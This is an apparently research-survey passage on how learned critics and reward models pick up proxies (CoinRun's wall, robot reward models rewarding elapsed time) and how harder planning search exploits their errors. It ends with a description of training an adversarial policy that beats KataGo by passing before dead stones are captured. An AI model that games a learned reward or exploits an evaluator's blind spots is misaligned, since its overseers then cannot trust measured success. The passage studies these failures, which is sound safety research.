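Langosco and colleagues trained the CoinRun agents with proximal policy optimization (PPO), an actor-critic method, and examined the critic separately. The actor and critic shared most of their network but had separate final layers.

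Langosco and colleagues recorded the critic's value estimates for 950 images from several stages of a level, with and without a coin in view. The estimates were much higher at the end of the level. The coin made no discernible difference at any stage, even at the end, where it had always been in training.

Langosco and colleagues then computed attribution maps, which show how strongly the critic's output responds to a small change in each pixel. The wall at the end of the level stood out at least as much as the coin. These maps are weaker evidence than the image comparison. The direction of an effect was often hard to interpret (a deadly buzzsaw sometimes seemed to raise the value), so the researchers relied only on its size. They concluded that the wall appeared to matter more than the coin, though the coin might still matter somewhat.

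In a third experiment, the end wall was permeable. In a typical episode, the critic's estimate peaked when the agent was just to the left of the wall, where the coin usually was in training. The agent still walked through the wall, as agents did in all 114 cases where they reached it. If the actor had been pursuing what the critic valued, it would have stopped at the wall or come back to it. The actor and the critic had learned different proxies from the same reward. The actor moved right, while the critic gave high values to being at the wall.

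This can happen because, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* points out, an actor needs features that help it choose actions, while a critic needs features that help it predict returns. In CoinRun, moving right is nearly always a good choice, but the expected return depends on how close the end is, and the wall is an obvious sign of that. *Studying the Interplay Between the Actor and Critic Representations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains more generally that a critic's features tend to be more specific to the level than an actor's, because the value of a state depends on everything that could follow in the current level. In one constructed example, the features that predicted value perfectly were not enough to choose the best action.

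A planner that used the CoinRun critic would therefore probably behave differently from the policy. At the permeable wall, it would score the near side higher than the far side and stay there. This is an inference, since Langosco and colleagues trained PPO agents that did not plan and never ran the critic inside a search. A critic trained alongside a planner would also learn from different experience, because the search would determine the moves.

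Even with a correct reward head, such a planner can head for the wall instead of the coin. Suppose the coin is 20 steps to the left and the wall 60 steps to the right. A search five steps deep reaches neither, so every predicted reward is zero, and the planner relies on the critic's estimates and goes right. A search 20 steps deep finds the coin, whose reward of 10 is worth 9.8 at the discount factor of 0.999 that Langosco and colleagues used. If the critic treats the wall as a certain reward of 10, going right scores about 9.4, so the planner turns back for the coin, though a slightly more optimistic critic would reverse that choice.

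The experiments don't show whether this critic had a wrong goal or made a wrong forecast. Reaching the coin ended the level, so the critic never learned the value of states that come after the reward. A high value at a bare wall could mean that the network values the wall itself, or that it still predicts a coin there. Looking one step further ahead wouldn't help in either case, because the next state is also beside the wall and gets the same high value.

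### Critics in richer environments

A critic can learn the right condition for a reward if training separates that condition from what usually occurs with it. In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) tested a PPO critic in Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. The agent earns a reward of 1 the first time it completes each of 22 tasks. One of the hardest is mining a diamond, which requires an iron pickaxe.

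The researchers took 3,483 states in which the agent faced a diamond and carried the pickaxe, then removed the diamond, the pickaxe or both. The critic gave the unaltered state the highest value in 95.6% of cases. This result alone doesn't rule out a critic that adds separate points for the diamond and the pickaxe. However, this critic usually gave lower values when the agent had more in its inventory, so if it were purely additive, it should have preferred the diamond without the pickaxe. The critic passed similar tests in 87.7% of cases for iron, which requires a stone pickaxe, and in 99.3% for telling ripe plants from unripe ones.

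Inventory is itself a proxy for how many rewards remain. The agent has no memory, and a full inventory usually means it has already collected most of the available rewards. Naderi and colleagues swapped the inventories of early and late states from 10,000 episodes. The late inventory lowered the critic's estimate for both states in 89.1% of episodes. An agent that started the game with a full set of tools would still have most of its rewards ahead of it, but this critic would probably predict few.

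The critic's values can follow the proxy even when it conflicts with the rules of the game. Mining stone requires a wooden pickaxe, yet the critic typically valued a state with stone and the pickaxe less than the same state without the pickaxe. Naderi and colleagues trained the main agent with only one random seed. They also took the diamond states from successful episodes, so the 95.6% applies to familiar situations.

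The difference from CoinRun is that, during training, Crafter's agent encountered diamonds both when it could mine them and when it couldn't, whereas the CoinRun agent never found a coin away from the wall.

Critics also miss real differences between states. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) compared critics' estimates with values measured by sampling. In language models working through problems, the measured value could change sharply from one reasoning step to the next while the critic's estimate barely moved. In FrozenLake, a small grid game, the estimates also became smoother as the maze grew. If a planner used such a critic, even a weak response to a proxy could determine which neighbouring state it chose, because the real differences between the states would barely affect their scores.

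### A reward predictor that learned the wrong rule

Reward predictors can learn proxies even from correct rewards in very simple environments. In *Understanding Learned Reward Functions*, Michaud, Gleave and Russell (2020) trained a network on the true rewards from an expert's play, much as MuZero trains its reward head. The environment was an 11-by-11 grid with a goal block in one of two corners. The agent earned a reward of 1 for covering the block and 0 otherwise, and the network received images of the grid before and after each move.

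The network needs both pictures to apply the correct rule, since the first shows where the goal is and the second shows whether the agent has covered it. But an attribution map showed that the network responded mainly to the second picture. Michaud and colleagues guessed that it had learned to output 0 if a goal block was visible there and 1 if none was. This rule works in training because the block disappears from view only when the agent covers it.

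They tested this guess with pictures that could not occur in training:

- When they removed the goal block altogether, the network output nearly 1, although the agent had reached nothing.
- When they added a second goal block and the agent covered one of the two, the output was close to 0 instead of 1.
- When they added many goal blocks, the output became negative.

Despite these errors, policies trained on the learned reward earned almost the same return as policies trained on the true one, even in a new environment with goals in both corners. There the network gave about 0 for covering a goal and slightly less for every other move, so reaching a goal still scored highest even though the values were wrong. Michaud and colleagues suggested an environment where the error would be disastrous, with an object that removes all the goal blocks when the agent touches it. The learned reward would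 favour touching the object, which earns no true reward. A planner with an accurate dynamics model could find this plan before trying it.

In a second case, the Atari game Seaquest, the reward predictor attended most consistently to the score display, which changes the moment the agent earns a point. In Breakout the display changes one step later, so it could not help predict the current reward, and the predictor attended to the ball instead.

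A feature can dominate a reward predictor's output without determining what an agent trained on that predictor will do. Hiding the score in Seaquest made the predictions much noisier, and a policy trained on them earned 540 points, compared with 712 when the score was visible. Policies trained on the true reward also did worse without the display, falling from 1,746 to 934, so the reward predictor alone can't explain the lower result.

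### Reward models that pass their tests and fail in use

Developers often train a reward model on comparisons, in which someone says which of two attempts at a task was better. In *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Tien, He and colleagues (2022) trained reward models on comparisons for three simulated robot tasks, using the true reward to label each comparison. The attempts came from an expert policy with varying amounts of random action mixed in, and each model learned from 52,326 comparisons. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true reward.

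| Task | Correct on unseen comparisons | Success when trained on learned reward | Success when trained on true reward | Learned reward's score for each policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching a target | 96.6% | 10% | 83% | 45.0 and 3.4 |
| Feeding a patient | 97.6% | 60% | 99% | 277.2 and 124.0 |
| Scratching an itch | 92.8% | 1% | 97% | 16.6 and 10.3 |

The first score in the last column is for the policy trained on the learned reward. In every task, the learned reward scored this failing policy higher than the successful one, so the failure was not due only to poor training.

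In almost every recorded attempt, the feeding robot approached the patient's mouth from the front, so the signed difference in position between spoon and mouth predicted the reward about as well as the distance did. The learned reward relied on the signed difference, so it would keep rising as the spoon moved past the mouth and behind the patient's head. In the reaching task, fast joint movement was weakly correlated with high reward. The trained robot folded its arm and spun at speeds absent from the recorded attempts.

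*Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) calls this kind of failure *reward confusion*. Tien and colleagues distinguish it from goal misgeneralization because the agent trains on a learned reward, not the true one. But their labels were correct in these runs, and the model failed because, as in CoinRun, the training data didn't separate the proxy from what mattered.

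In the reaching task, performance improved greatly, and almost steadily, as irrelevant inputs were removed. Removing them did not help in the feeding task, because the reward model was misusing a relevant input. Hiding relevant inputs did harm. When the feeding reward model could not observe the food, the resulting policy succeeded 4% of the time, compared with 97% when the model had all the relevant information. A policy trained on the true reward with the same restricted view succeeded 99% of the time, so the reward model needed to observe the food to judge feeding, even though the robot could feed the patient without observing it.

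Reward models with higher validation accuracy did not always lead to better policies. In one case, models that were right on 99.5% of validation comparisons led to worse policies than models that were right on 98.5% and had learned from less data. To see why, Tien and colleagues measured the distance between learned and true rewards using EPIC, which ignores differences that can't affect the best policy. On the states used to train the reward model, a larger network was closer to the true reward than a smaller one (0.210 versus 0.233). On the states that the trained policies visited, the larger network was farther from the true reward (0.707 versus 0.598).

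But in HalfCheetah, where a simulated two-legged body learns to run, the learned reward roughly agreed with the true reward once the model had at least 7,140 comparisons. The true reward depends almost entirely on forward speed, which was one of the model's inputs. Policies still performed poorly with the largest dataset, but Tien and colleagues attributed this to the policy's training, because the successful policy scored higher under the learned reward.

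### Training a fresh agent on a learned reward

A reward model often learns alongside an agent that supplies its examples, and the agent's good behaviour can hide the model's flaws. McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023) tested for such flaws in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* by freezing the finished reward model and training a new agent on it from scratch.

In HalfCheetah, McKinney and colleagues varied how long the original agent trained between rounds of comparisons while keeping the total at 2,000 comparisons. For each setting, they trained ten reward models and five new agents per model. Longer training made the original agents better but the new agents worse. With the longest training, most of the compared clips showed good running. They suspect that the reward model learned too little about poor movement to guide an agent that starts with random actions.

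Their second experiment comes closer to planning. The environment was a grid with two rooms, and the agent earned reward for staying in the inner one. McKinney and colleagues calculated a nearly optimal policy for the frozen reward instead of training the new agent. A planner with a perfect dynamics model and an unlimited search budget would do much the same. Some of these policies did substantially better than the original agent, but almost as many did much worse, with returns near zero.

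The original agents had spent little time in the outer room, so the network had little data on it and sometimes gave a state there a falsely high score. If that score exceeded every score in the inner room, the calculated policy went to the outer room. When McKinney and colleagues averaged five reward networks, these false scores were lower and every calculated policy did at least as well as its original agent. The averaging hardly changed the original agents' performance, so watching those agents would not have revealed which rewards were sound.

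The failure depends on the environment. In a single small room with one rewarded corner, the new policies did slightly better than the original agents, and training the original agents for longer did no harm.

More recent results are also mixed. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) describes a method for correcting a faulty reward function and includes the same kind of test, in which new policies are trained on the repaired rewards. These policies were nearly optimal in simulations of traffic control, glucose monitoring and a pandemic. In glucose monitoring, however, performance got worse when the new policy trained for far more steps than the repair process had used. A learned reward that works for a new agent can therefore still fail under stronger optimization.

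### Robot reward models in 2026

Newer reward models for robots use large networks pretrained on images and text, and they score videos of many tasks. A robot can also use such a model to choose among proposed actions by scoring their predicted results.

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *Position*, compared three of these models with human judgements of real robot attempts. On picking up and placing objects, the models agreed with people about which attempt was better 72% to 77% of the time. On tool use, they agreed 52% to 62% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. In one video, a robot lifted a lid and knocked it into a bowl it had been told to avoid, but all three models gave the attempt high scores. The paper attributes such errors to the models relying on signs of progress that accompanied success in training data with few failures. Showing one model videos of real failures improved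 its accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, while written descriptions of failures made little difference.

Elapsed time is a particularly easy proxy to learn. In a successful demonstration, later frames are nearly always closer to completion, so a model can score well on such videos by steadily raising its estimate. *RoboValue* (2026) tests for this by playing the recorded states in reverse while the clock runs forward. If the model has learned to follow elapsed time instead of the task, its estimates will keep rising when they should fall.

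Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, tested 27 evaluators on 1,117 videos of real robots. The strongest models' final scores ranked whole attempts well enough to choose among them, but their moment-by-moment scores followed how far the attempt had progressed more closely than the actual state of the task. None signalled when it lacked the camera view needed to judge the task, so a planner would get no warning that the score was unreliable.

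Reward models can make obvious errors. *RoboReward* (2026) reports that Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model designed for robotics, gave full marks to an attempt that left a drawer shut and 2 out of 5 to one that opened it. *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes an agent that trained on a pretrained model's scores for an assembly task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. Liang and colleagues also cite an experiment in which optimizing against a frozen learned reward increased both successes and cases where the robot handled the wrong object, so a robot can exploit a reward model's errors without its success rate falling.

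In these newer models, as in earlier ones, accuracy on familiar attempts is poor evidence of what a model rewards elsewhere. The newer models cover far more tasks, though, and rank clearly different outcomes fairly well.

### From inspecting a predictor to predicting a planner

Inspecting a learned critic or reward model should reveal more about how a planner will behave than about how a policy will, because a planner uses the model's scores to choose its actions. In CoinRun, the critic's preference for the wall didn't predict what the actor, a policy, did at the permeable wall.

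The useful comparison is between outcomes that the planner could choose. In the grid with two goals, nearly every output of Michaud and colleagues' reward predictor was wrong, but the best move still scored highest. A predictor can also be almost exactly right and still put the two best plans in the wrong order. Some of the Crafter comparisons show that the critic links diamonds to pickaxes, but an agent standing before a diamond can't choose whether it made a pickaxe earlier.

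None of these experiments tests how reward and value predictors score states predicted by a learned dynamics function. MuZero's search depends on such scores, but editing a screen image tests only how the network scores the root state. The same reward head's output might reflect a missing coin in a real image but not in a state predicted ten steps ahead, if the dynamics function had dropped that detail.

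The inputs that researchers choose to inspect may also leave out the states that a search would find. Tien and colleagues' larger network looked better than the smaller one until they measured both on the states that optimization had reached. To run a similar test on a planner, researchers could save the highest-scoring states from many searches, carry out the plans that lead to them in a simulator, and compare the predicted scores with the returns. Repeating the test with larger search budgets would show whether the planner was finding better plans or larger errors.

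## Experiments that vary how hard the planner searches

Several research groups have frozen a planner's predictors and changed only the search. If the predicted score keeps improving while the true result gets worse, the search is selecting plans that the predictors overrate. Replacing a learned component with its real counterpart, for example by searching in the real simulator, then shows which component the errors come from.

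A predictor that overrates many plans for unrelated reasons makes a planner erratic. If the predictor's errors instead follow a coherent proxy, such as reaching the wall in CoinRun, they can cause goal misgeneralization.

### More simulations for a trained MuZero

Hamrick and colleagues trained MuZero agents with 10 to 50 simulations per move and then tested them with up to 625. The seven tasks were two Atari games, Minipacman (a simplified Pac-Man), the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban, and three that involved controlling simulated bodies. Scores were scaled so that the usual search budget gave 100%. Searching at test time raised scores by only 7.4 percentage points over no search, and at 625 simulations the median score was 4.7 points below the score at the usual budget.

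More simulations helped in Sokoban and in Acrobot, where the agent balances a double pendulum, but hurt in Minipacman. The other four tasks showed no clear trend.

The researchers then kept the learned value network and policy prior but ran the same search in the real simulator, which supplies true next states and rewards. With this change, more simulations tended to raise scores in every task except the Atari game Hero, and the score in Ms. Pac-Man more than doubled. These results overstate what a better learned model could achieve, because the simulator also contains information not shown on screen, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible. Even so, the median gain over the baseline was only about 2 points.

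The harm at 625 simulations therefore came mainly from the learned dynamics or reward predictions. Hamrick and colleagues suggest that small dynamics errors accumulated along the imagined paths. Such errors would be scattered, and the researchers report no particular feature that the model overrated.

### Search without the policy prior

Replacing tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper, hurt performance far more. Any amount of breadth-first search made performance collapse, even in the real simulator, where the value network was the only learned part the search relied on.

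Sokoban has five actions, so five simulations are enough to score the result of each action once. The agent then takes the action with the highest score. This agent did substantially worse than one that followed the policy prior without searching.

Hamrick and colleagues infer that the value network makes larger errors on actions to which the policy prior assigns low probability. MuZero seldom takes these actions in training, so the states that follow are unfamiliar and training has not corrected their predicted values. Ordinary tree search mostly avoids such actions, whereas breadth-first search scores them along with familiar ones and picks the action with the highest score. In games with sparse rewards, the search can often compare actions only by their predicted values.

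Breadth-first search also differed from the usual search in two other ways. It passed the highest value up the tree instead of the average, and it chose the action with the best score instead of the one with the most visits. Taking the highest of many values could itself produce optimism, but that can't explain the failure in Sokoban after five simulations, when each action has only one score and the highest and the average are the same. That failure must come from ignoring the prior and relying directly on the scores. It is an effect of search-induced shift that occurs even with a very small search budget.

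He and colleagues found a similar pattern in MuZero's other learned parts. They estimated the value of each leaf by playing random moves inside the learned model instead of using the value network, so all errors came from the dynamics and reward predictions. In three games, predicted returns were least accurate for the action sequences that MuZero was least likely to take. When they replaced the policy prior with equal probabilities for all actions, search still worked to some extent in Cart Pole, a pole-balancing task, but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout.

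The policy prior thus not only saves time but also keeps the search where the predictors are accurate. This protection weakens as the search budget grows. According to Hamrick and colleagues, depth-limited tree search approaches the breadth-first result as the number of simulations increases. The prior also has to suit the current environment. A prior that had learned to run to the wall, as the CoinRun agents did, would lead the search there.

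The errors in both studies were systematic in that they grew as actions became less familiar. Neither study looked for a feature that the overrated states shared, so neither provides evidence of a coherent proxy.

### Unfamiliar mazes

One of Hamrick and colleagues' experiments also changed the environment, which goal misgeneralization requires. They trained Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 randomly generated mazes and tested them on new ones, including a hand-made maze in a different style. When the agents planned with the learned model, reward rose very slightly up to 125 simulations and then fell sharply, whereas with the real simulator it didn't begin to fall until 3,125 simulations.

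Perfect dynamics and rewards delayed the decline by a factor of 25 but did not prevent it. Hamrick and colleagues attribute the decline with the learned model to accumulating errors in that model, and the later decline with perfect dynamics and rewards to errors in the value network and the policy prior. The later decline was milder than the collapse under breadth-first search because the prior kept the search closer to familiar play.

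Up to that point, search in the simulator helped, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But their scores levelled off far below those of agents trained directly on the test mazes. A value network that has seen only five mazes could easily learn a proxy, such as associating certain corridors with value. The experiment measured only reward, so it can't show whether the agents were heading for something in particular when they lost points.

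### Gradient search on a learned world model

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured optimism directly while a planner searched. Their planner, H-JEPA, controls a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. Like DINO-WM, it looks for actions whose predicted result is close to a goal picture. Its upper levels choose subgoals and its lowest level movements. It starts from random action sequences and adjusts them in up to 90 gradient steps, each of which lowers the predicted distance to the goal.

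Liu and colleagues saved 720 states, stopped the search at several points, and carried out the resulting plans from those same states. The true error, meaning the distance between where the robot ended up and its target, averaged 25.3 before the search, 23.0 after 10 steps, 22.8 after 30 and 23.4 after 90. After 90 steps, the model predicted an error of only about 6.7, so its optimism (the true error minus the predicted error) had risen from 8.6 to 16.7.

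A short derivation shows why later steps achieve so little. Let $C_{\text{true}}(a)$ be the true error of an action sequence $a$, and $\epsilon(a)$ the optimism about it. The predicted error is then

$$C_{\text{pred}}(a) = C_{\text{true}}(a) - \epsilon(a)$$

The planner moves the actions in the direction that lowers the predicted error fastest:

$$-\nabla C_{\text{pred}} = -\nabla C_{\text{true}} + \nabla \epsilon$$

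The first term on the right improves the plan, and the second makes the model more wrong about it. For a small step of size $\eta$, the true error changes by about

$$\Delta C_{\text{true}} \approx -\eta\,\lVert\nabla C_{\text{true}}\rVert^2 + \eta\,\nabla C_{\text{true}} \cdot \nabla \epsilon$$

Suppose the two gradients are at right angles, so the last term is zero, and let $\nabla\epsilon$ have length 1. Early in the search, when $\nabla C_{\text{true}}$ might have length 3, a step lowers the true error by $9\eta$ and raises optimism by $\eta$. Near the best reachable plan, where the length might be 0.5, the same step lowers the true error by $0.25\eta$ and still raises optimism by $\eta$. If the gradients point in similar directions, the last term is positive and can outweigh the first, so the plan gets worse. The slight rise between steps 30 and 90 would fit this.

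Choosing from a fixed list of plans demands less of the model, because errors shared by all the plans cancel out and it doesn't matter how steeply the error changes between the plans. To test the model in this role, Liu and colleagues took eight plans from each of three sources at 300 states and executed them all.

| Source of the plans | Rank correlation of predicted and true error | Model picks the best of eight | True error of the plan it picks | Average optimism |
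|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded actions from similar states | 0.41 | 27% | 30.1 | 1.9 |
| Learned proposals | 0.28 | 22% | 23.0 | 1.2 |
| Gradient search | −0.03 | 12% | 24.3 | 17.4 |

A random pick would find the best plan 12.5% of the time, so the model's ranking of the optimized plans was useless. This is probably due in part to the search having already selected each plan for low predicted error, which probably made their predictions too similar to rank well. The optimism of 17.4 is clearer evidence that the search had found the model's errors.

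CriticJEPA, the new planner, mainly chooses among proposed actions. Liu and colleagues trained a network on recorded trajectories to propose actions that lead from a given state towards a given goal. At each level, the planner draws up to 200 proposals, uses the frozen world model to predict where they lead, and picks the one with the lowest predicted cost. A second version improves each proposal with five gradient steps before choosing, and penalizes moving far from the original.

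H-JEPA completed 67.6% of the maze tasks. CriticJEPA completed 44.7% when it followed a single proposal, 78.7% when it chose among many, and 89.1% when it also took five gradient steps. This last version used a twenty-sixth of H-JEPA's computation. On one of the three world models, two gradient steps raised success from 84.0% to 94.7%, but with twenty steps it was only 90.7%. H-JEPA and CriticJEPA used the same frozen world models, so many of H-JEPA's failures came from the way it searched.

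The score in these experiments is a fixed distance measure, so the error lies in the learned dynamics. The error is mostly scattered, but among the tasks that H-JEPA solved in some runs and failed in others, 14.3% of the top-level subgoals in failed runs were within 0.8 metres of a wall, compared with 7.1% in successful runs. A few were inside walls. The planner still had the right goal, but the learned dynamics predicted a route to it that didn't exist.

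### Other searches on world models

Searching longer can lower a planner's success rate. In one of Tian and colleagues' tasks, called Wall, the planner succeeded 56% of the time after 11 rounds of search, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60. On their other two tasks, success fell only slightly, from 68% to 64% and from 80% to 77%. The predicted cost fell by a factor of 30 to 200 on all three. Plans can fail even when few of their actions are extreme. On a task with a cube, only 3% of the actions lay outside the range in the training data, and restricting the search to that range did not reduce the number of problems that the planner solved at first but failed after searching further. The model had mispredicted the results of unusual combinations of ordinary actions.

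Planning with longer units of action can give search more room to exploit errors in the dynamics model. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added an upper level to a planner that pushes a T-shaped block to a target. The upper level searches over *macro-actions*, each a list of numbers that summarizes a stretch of movement, and predicts the subgoals they lead to. When the goal was 50 steps away, the success rate fell from 52.7% with the original planner to 38.7% with the upper level added.

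To find the cause, Caselli and colleagues compared two-stage forecasts with the recorded data. With recorded macro-actions, the forecast error was 0.081 for the first subgoal and 0.216 for the second. With macro-actions the planner chose, it was 0.347 for the first and 0.011 for the second. The search minimized the predicted distance to the goal at the end, so the final prediction looked excellent, but the lower level had to aim for the first subgoal, which was poor. When they supplied true future states as subgoals instead, success rose to 73.3%.

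They then kept the same model but restricted the search to macro-actions close to those in the training data. The success rate rose from 38.7% to 48.7%, and from 15.3% to 32.7% for goals 75 steps away. As in CriticJEPA, the error was in the dynamics, not in a learned reward, and the search made it worse by moving away from the training data.

*Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?* (2026) reports that a wider search can also raise success without a change in how plans are scored. On the block-pushing task, planning once with 9,000 action sequences succeeded 67.4% of the time, compared with 36.1% for a planner that replanned along the way but scored only 1,920 sequences per episode. In a maze, replanning with the smaller search did better, at 89.6% against 77.1%. These results may differ from the earlier ones because the planners use extra computation differently. Drawing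 more candidates adds good plans as well as overrated ones, while refining the same candidates keeps moving them towards whatever the model overrates. Replanning also replaces a wrong forecast with a fresh observation.

The distance to a goal image can itself be a coherent proxy. Two places may be close together but slow to travel between, for example because a wall separates them. In such cases, *Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) found that a learned critic resolved failures that more search did not. The error is systematic and lies in the score, but designers chose the distance measure, so it is closer to a misspecified objective than to goal misgeneralization.

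### Value overestimation in TD-MPC2

TD-MPC2 searches only three steps ahead and relies on its value network to estimate the rewards after that. *TD-M(PC)²* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared the network's estimates with the returns the learned policy earned. The estimates were 15% too high for a simple hopping body, 231% too high for a trotting dog, and 2,159% too high for a running humanoid with 61 controls.

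Lin and colleagues explain that the planner gathers the training data, while the value network estimates the returns of the learned policy. If the planner avoids states the policy would visit, overestimates there remain uncorrected. They illustrate this with a small graph in which the value network overrates one of two final states. From the left-hand start, looking one step ahead is enough for the planner to take the best route, so it never visits the overrated state. From the right-hand start, the same error misleads it. Search can therefore delay corrective feedback, since an agent that simply followed the value network would have visited the overrated state early and learned its true value.

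In *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Chang, Henaff and colleagues (2026) measured overestimation of the planner's own returns. When they added TD-MPC2's search to MR.Q, a similar method that normally acts without searching, overestimation rose in nearly every task and performance improved in only one of 17, a simulated ant. The same search improved TD-MPC2 on most tasks from one of the two benchmarks. The two methods' dynamics models were about equally accurate, so inaccurate dynamics can't explain the difference. Chang and colleagues attribute it to the value network.

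These results are weaker evidence about search than the MuZero tests because the predictors weren't fixed. Turning on the search changed the data that the value network learned from as well as how the agent chose actions. More varied data can also help. *Dream-MPC* (2026) reports that TD-MPC2 trained without planning greatly underestimated values, apparently because it had never tried the actions that led to higher returns. Planning during training partly corrected such errors.

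A deeper search can give poor results without exploiting a predictor. Chang and colleagues give an example in which every part is perfect. At each step, only one of ten actions keeps the agent on the path to a reward, and the other nine end its chances. A thousand random three-step plans have a 63% chance of including the right one, but a thousand random ten-step plans have a one in ten million chance.

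The TD-MPC2 studies locate the error in the value network but don't show what the overrated states have in common. Unfamiliar actions and bootstrapping are enough to explain overestimates of this size, so there is no need to assume the network learned a proxy.

### Harder search on a learned reward

Bakshi and Bose's *Goodhart in the Planner* (2026) comes closest to testing a planner whose reward predictor has learned the wrong thing. They trained reward models on comparisons between short clips of behaviour, then froze the models and had a planner optimize their scores. The planner used the true simulator, so its dynamics were perfect, and it had no value network.

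At each step, the planner draws 256 variations on a plan from a *cloned policy*, which is a policy trained to imitate existing behaviour. It weights each variation in proportion to $e^{U/\lambda}$, where $U$ is the variation's predicted score, and performs the first action of the weighted average. Lowering the temperature $\lambda$ makes the planner search harder. If one plan scores a point more than another, it gets 1.4 times the other's weight at $\lambda = 3$, but nearly all of their combined weight at $\lambda = 0.01$.

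| Task and labels | Cloned policy alone | Learned reward, gentle search | Learned reward, hard search | True reward, hard search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, crowd workers | 412 | 480 | 262 | 980 |
| Hopper, crowd workers | 502 | 468 | 356 | 396 |
| Opening a drawer, 500 simulated labels | 898 | 707 | 504 | 1,090 |
| Opening a drawer, 300 human labels | 898 | 851 | 216 | 1,090 |
| Sliding a plate, 500 simulated labels | 1,111 | 950 | 436 | 1,139 |

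All the numbers are true returns. Hard search on a learned reward did worse than gentle search in every row, and worse than not searching. With the human labels, the robot opened the drawer in all 20 runs under gentle search and in none under hard search. In Hopper, hard search lowered the return from 575 to 396 even when the planner used the true reward, because the planner looks only 20 steps ahead and misses later falls. The learned reward therefore did not cause all of the loss in Hopper.

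Results from a different search method support the same conclusion. It was the strongest method tested when it used the true reward, but the worst on the robot-arm tasks when it used the learned one. On the plate task, its return was 68 and it never succeeded.

The mathematics gives a condition for when harder search stops helping. Let $q$ be the distribution of proposed plans, $V$ a plan's true return, and $\eta = 1/\lambda$. The weights form a new distribution $p_\eta$, proportional to $q\,e^{\eta U}$. Differentiating the average true return under these weights gives

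$$\frac{d}{d\eta}\,\mathbb{E}_{p_\eta}[V] = \mathbb{E}_{p_\eta}\big[V\,(U - \mathbb{E}_{p_\eta}[U])\big] = \operatorname{Cov}_{p_\eta}(V, U)$$

The average true return of the selected plans rises exactly as long as predicted and true returns have a positive covariance among the plans the search currently favours. Accuracy on other plans does not directly affect this. One drawer model matched 88% of the held-out test comparisons, but its scores correlated at only 0.07 with the true returns of the planner's proposals. The Hopper model had a correlation of only 0.08 on its labelled data but 0.66 on the proposals.

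Search sometimes helped. With 2,000 simulated labels, hard search raised the return on the drawer task from 899 to 948, although it still failed on the plate task. On a window-opening task, search helped at every number of labels tested. Varying the cloned policy's plan lowered the return only slightly on that task, so searching with the learned reward could more than make up the loss.

The error in these experiments lies in the learned reward, and some of it looks coherent. With simulated labels, the arm moved to a corner of the workspace that the model rated highly but the data did not cover. With human labels, it made a pulling movement about 10 centimetres short of the handle. A model that rewards pulling whether or not the hand holds anything would produce this behaviour, though Bakshi and Bose did not test that explanation. Reward models trained on the same labels from different random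 starting weights also shared many of their mistakes. Their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8, which would be unlikely if the errors were purely random.

The failure didn't require incorrect labels. The human labeller couldn't decide between the two clips in 55 of the 300 pairs. When Bakshi and Bose left out those pairs and labelled the rest correctly, the planner never opened the drawer under hard search. When they labelled all 300 correctly, it opened the drawer in 6 of 10 runs. As in goal misgeneralization, the feedback was correct but didn't cover distinctions that mattered later. But the planner worked in the same environment that the training data came from, so the search alone produced the distribution shift.

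The results support part of Turner's argument, since harder search made a planner fail where a policy without search succeeded. They don't settle the dispute with Shah, because the cloned policy never learned from the comparisons and so could not have acquired the reward model's mistakes.

The pattern also held with a learned dynamics model. On the drawer task, hard search lowered the return from 842 to 650 with the learned reward but reached 1,013 with the true reward. A reward model that scored camera images was about as accurate as the earlier model on held-out comparisons (87% against 88%), but under hard search the robot opened the drawer in only 1 of 10 runs.

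### A planner with a misgeneralized critic

A search of preprints from June 2025 to November 2026 found no experiment that runs a planner on a critic known to have misgeneralized, such as the CoinRun critic. Older work may include one. The MuZero studies tested value networks but did not determine what those networks had learned.

Such an experiment would need several critics, trained on the same levels from different random starting weights, to tell a coherent proxy from scattered errors. Each critic would guide the same search in the true simulator, on levels where the coin has been moved. As the search budget grows, the planners should end up in different places if the errors are scattered, whereas more and more of them should end up at the wall if the critics share a proxy.

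## Observation of strong planners: misjudged groups in Go

The closest thing to such an experiment comes from Go. KataGo's value network reliably misjudges one kind of shape, and researchers have tested the program on that shape with anywhere from no search to a billion visits per move (a visit is one simulation of the tree search). KataGo plays far better than any human, so general weakness can't explain the failure.

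### Liberties, living groups and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossings of a 19-by-19 grid, and the one who controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that are adjacent along the lines form a *group*. The empty points next to a group are its *liberties*. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board.

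A group is *alive* if the opponent can't capture it even by moving first, usually because it encloses two separate empty points that the opponent can't fill at once. A group is *dead* if its owner can no longer save it, although it may stay on the board for another hundred moves. To judge who is winning, a player has to know which groups are alive.

Most groups have the shape of a branching line. Occasionally one closes into a ring around some enemy stones, and researchers call this a *cyclic group*. It can be captured like any other group if the opponent surrounds it from outside and fills its liberties.

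### The attack

*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* describes training a second program to beat KataGo. This attacker played repeatedly against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own moves. Its search used KataGo's network, rather than its own, to predict KataGo's moves. The attacker started against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

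The first successful attacker won by passing. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and under the computer rules that KataGo trained on, dead stones still count unless someone has captured them. KataGo without search passed before it had captured these stones. After its last move, its network estimated a chance of winning above 99.5% and a lead of about 135 points, although it was one move from losing by about 86. A search of 32 visits was enough to stop this attack because the loss was so few moves away that even a tiny search could reach the end of the game.

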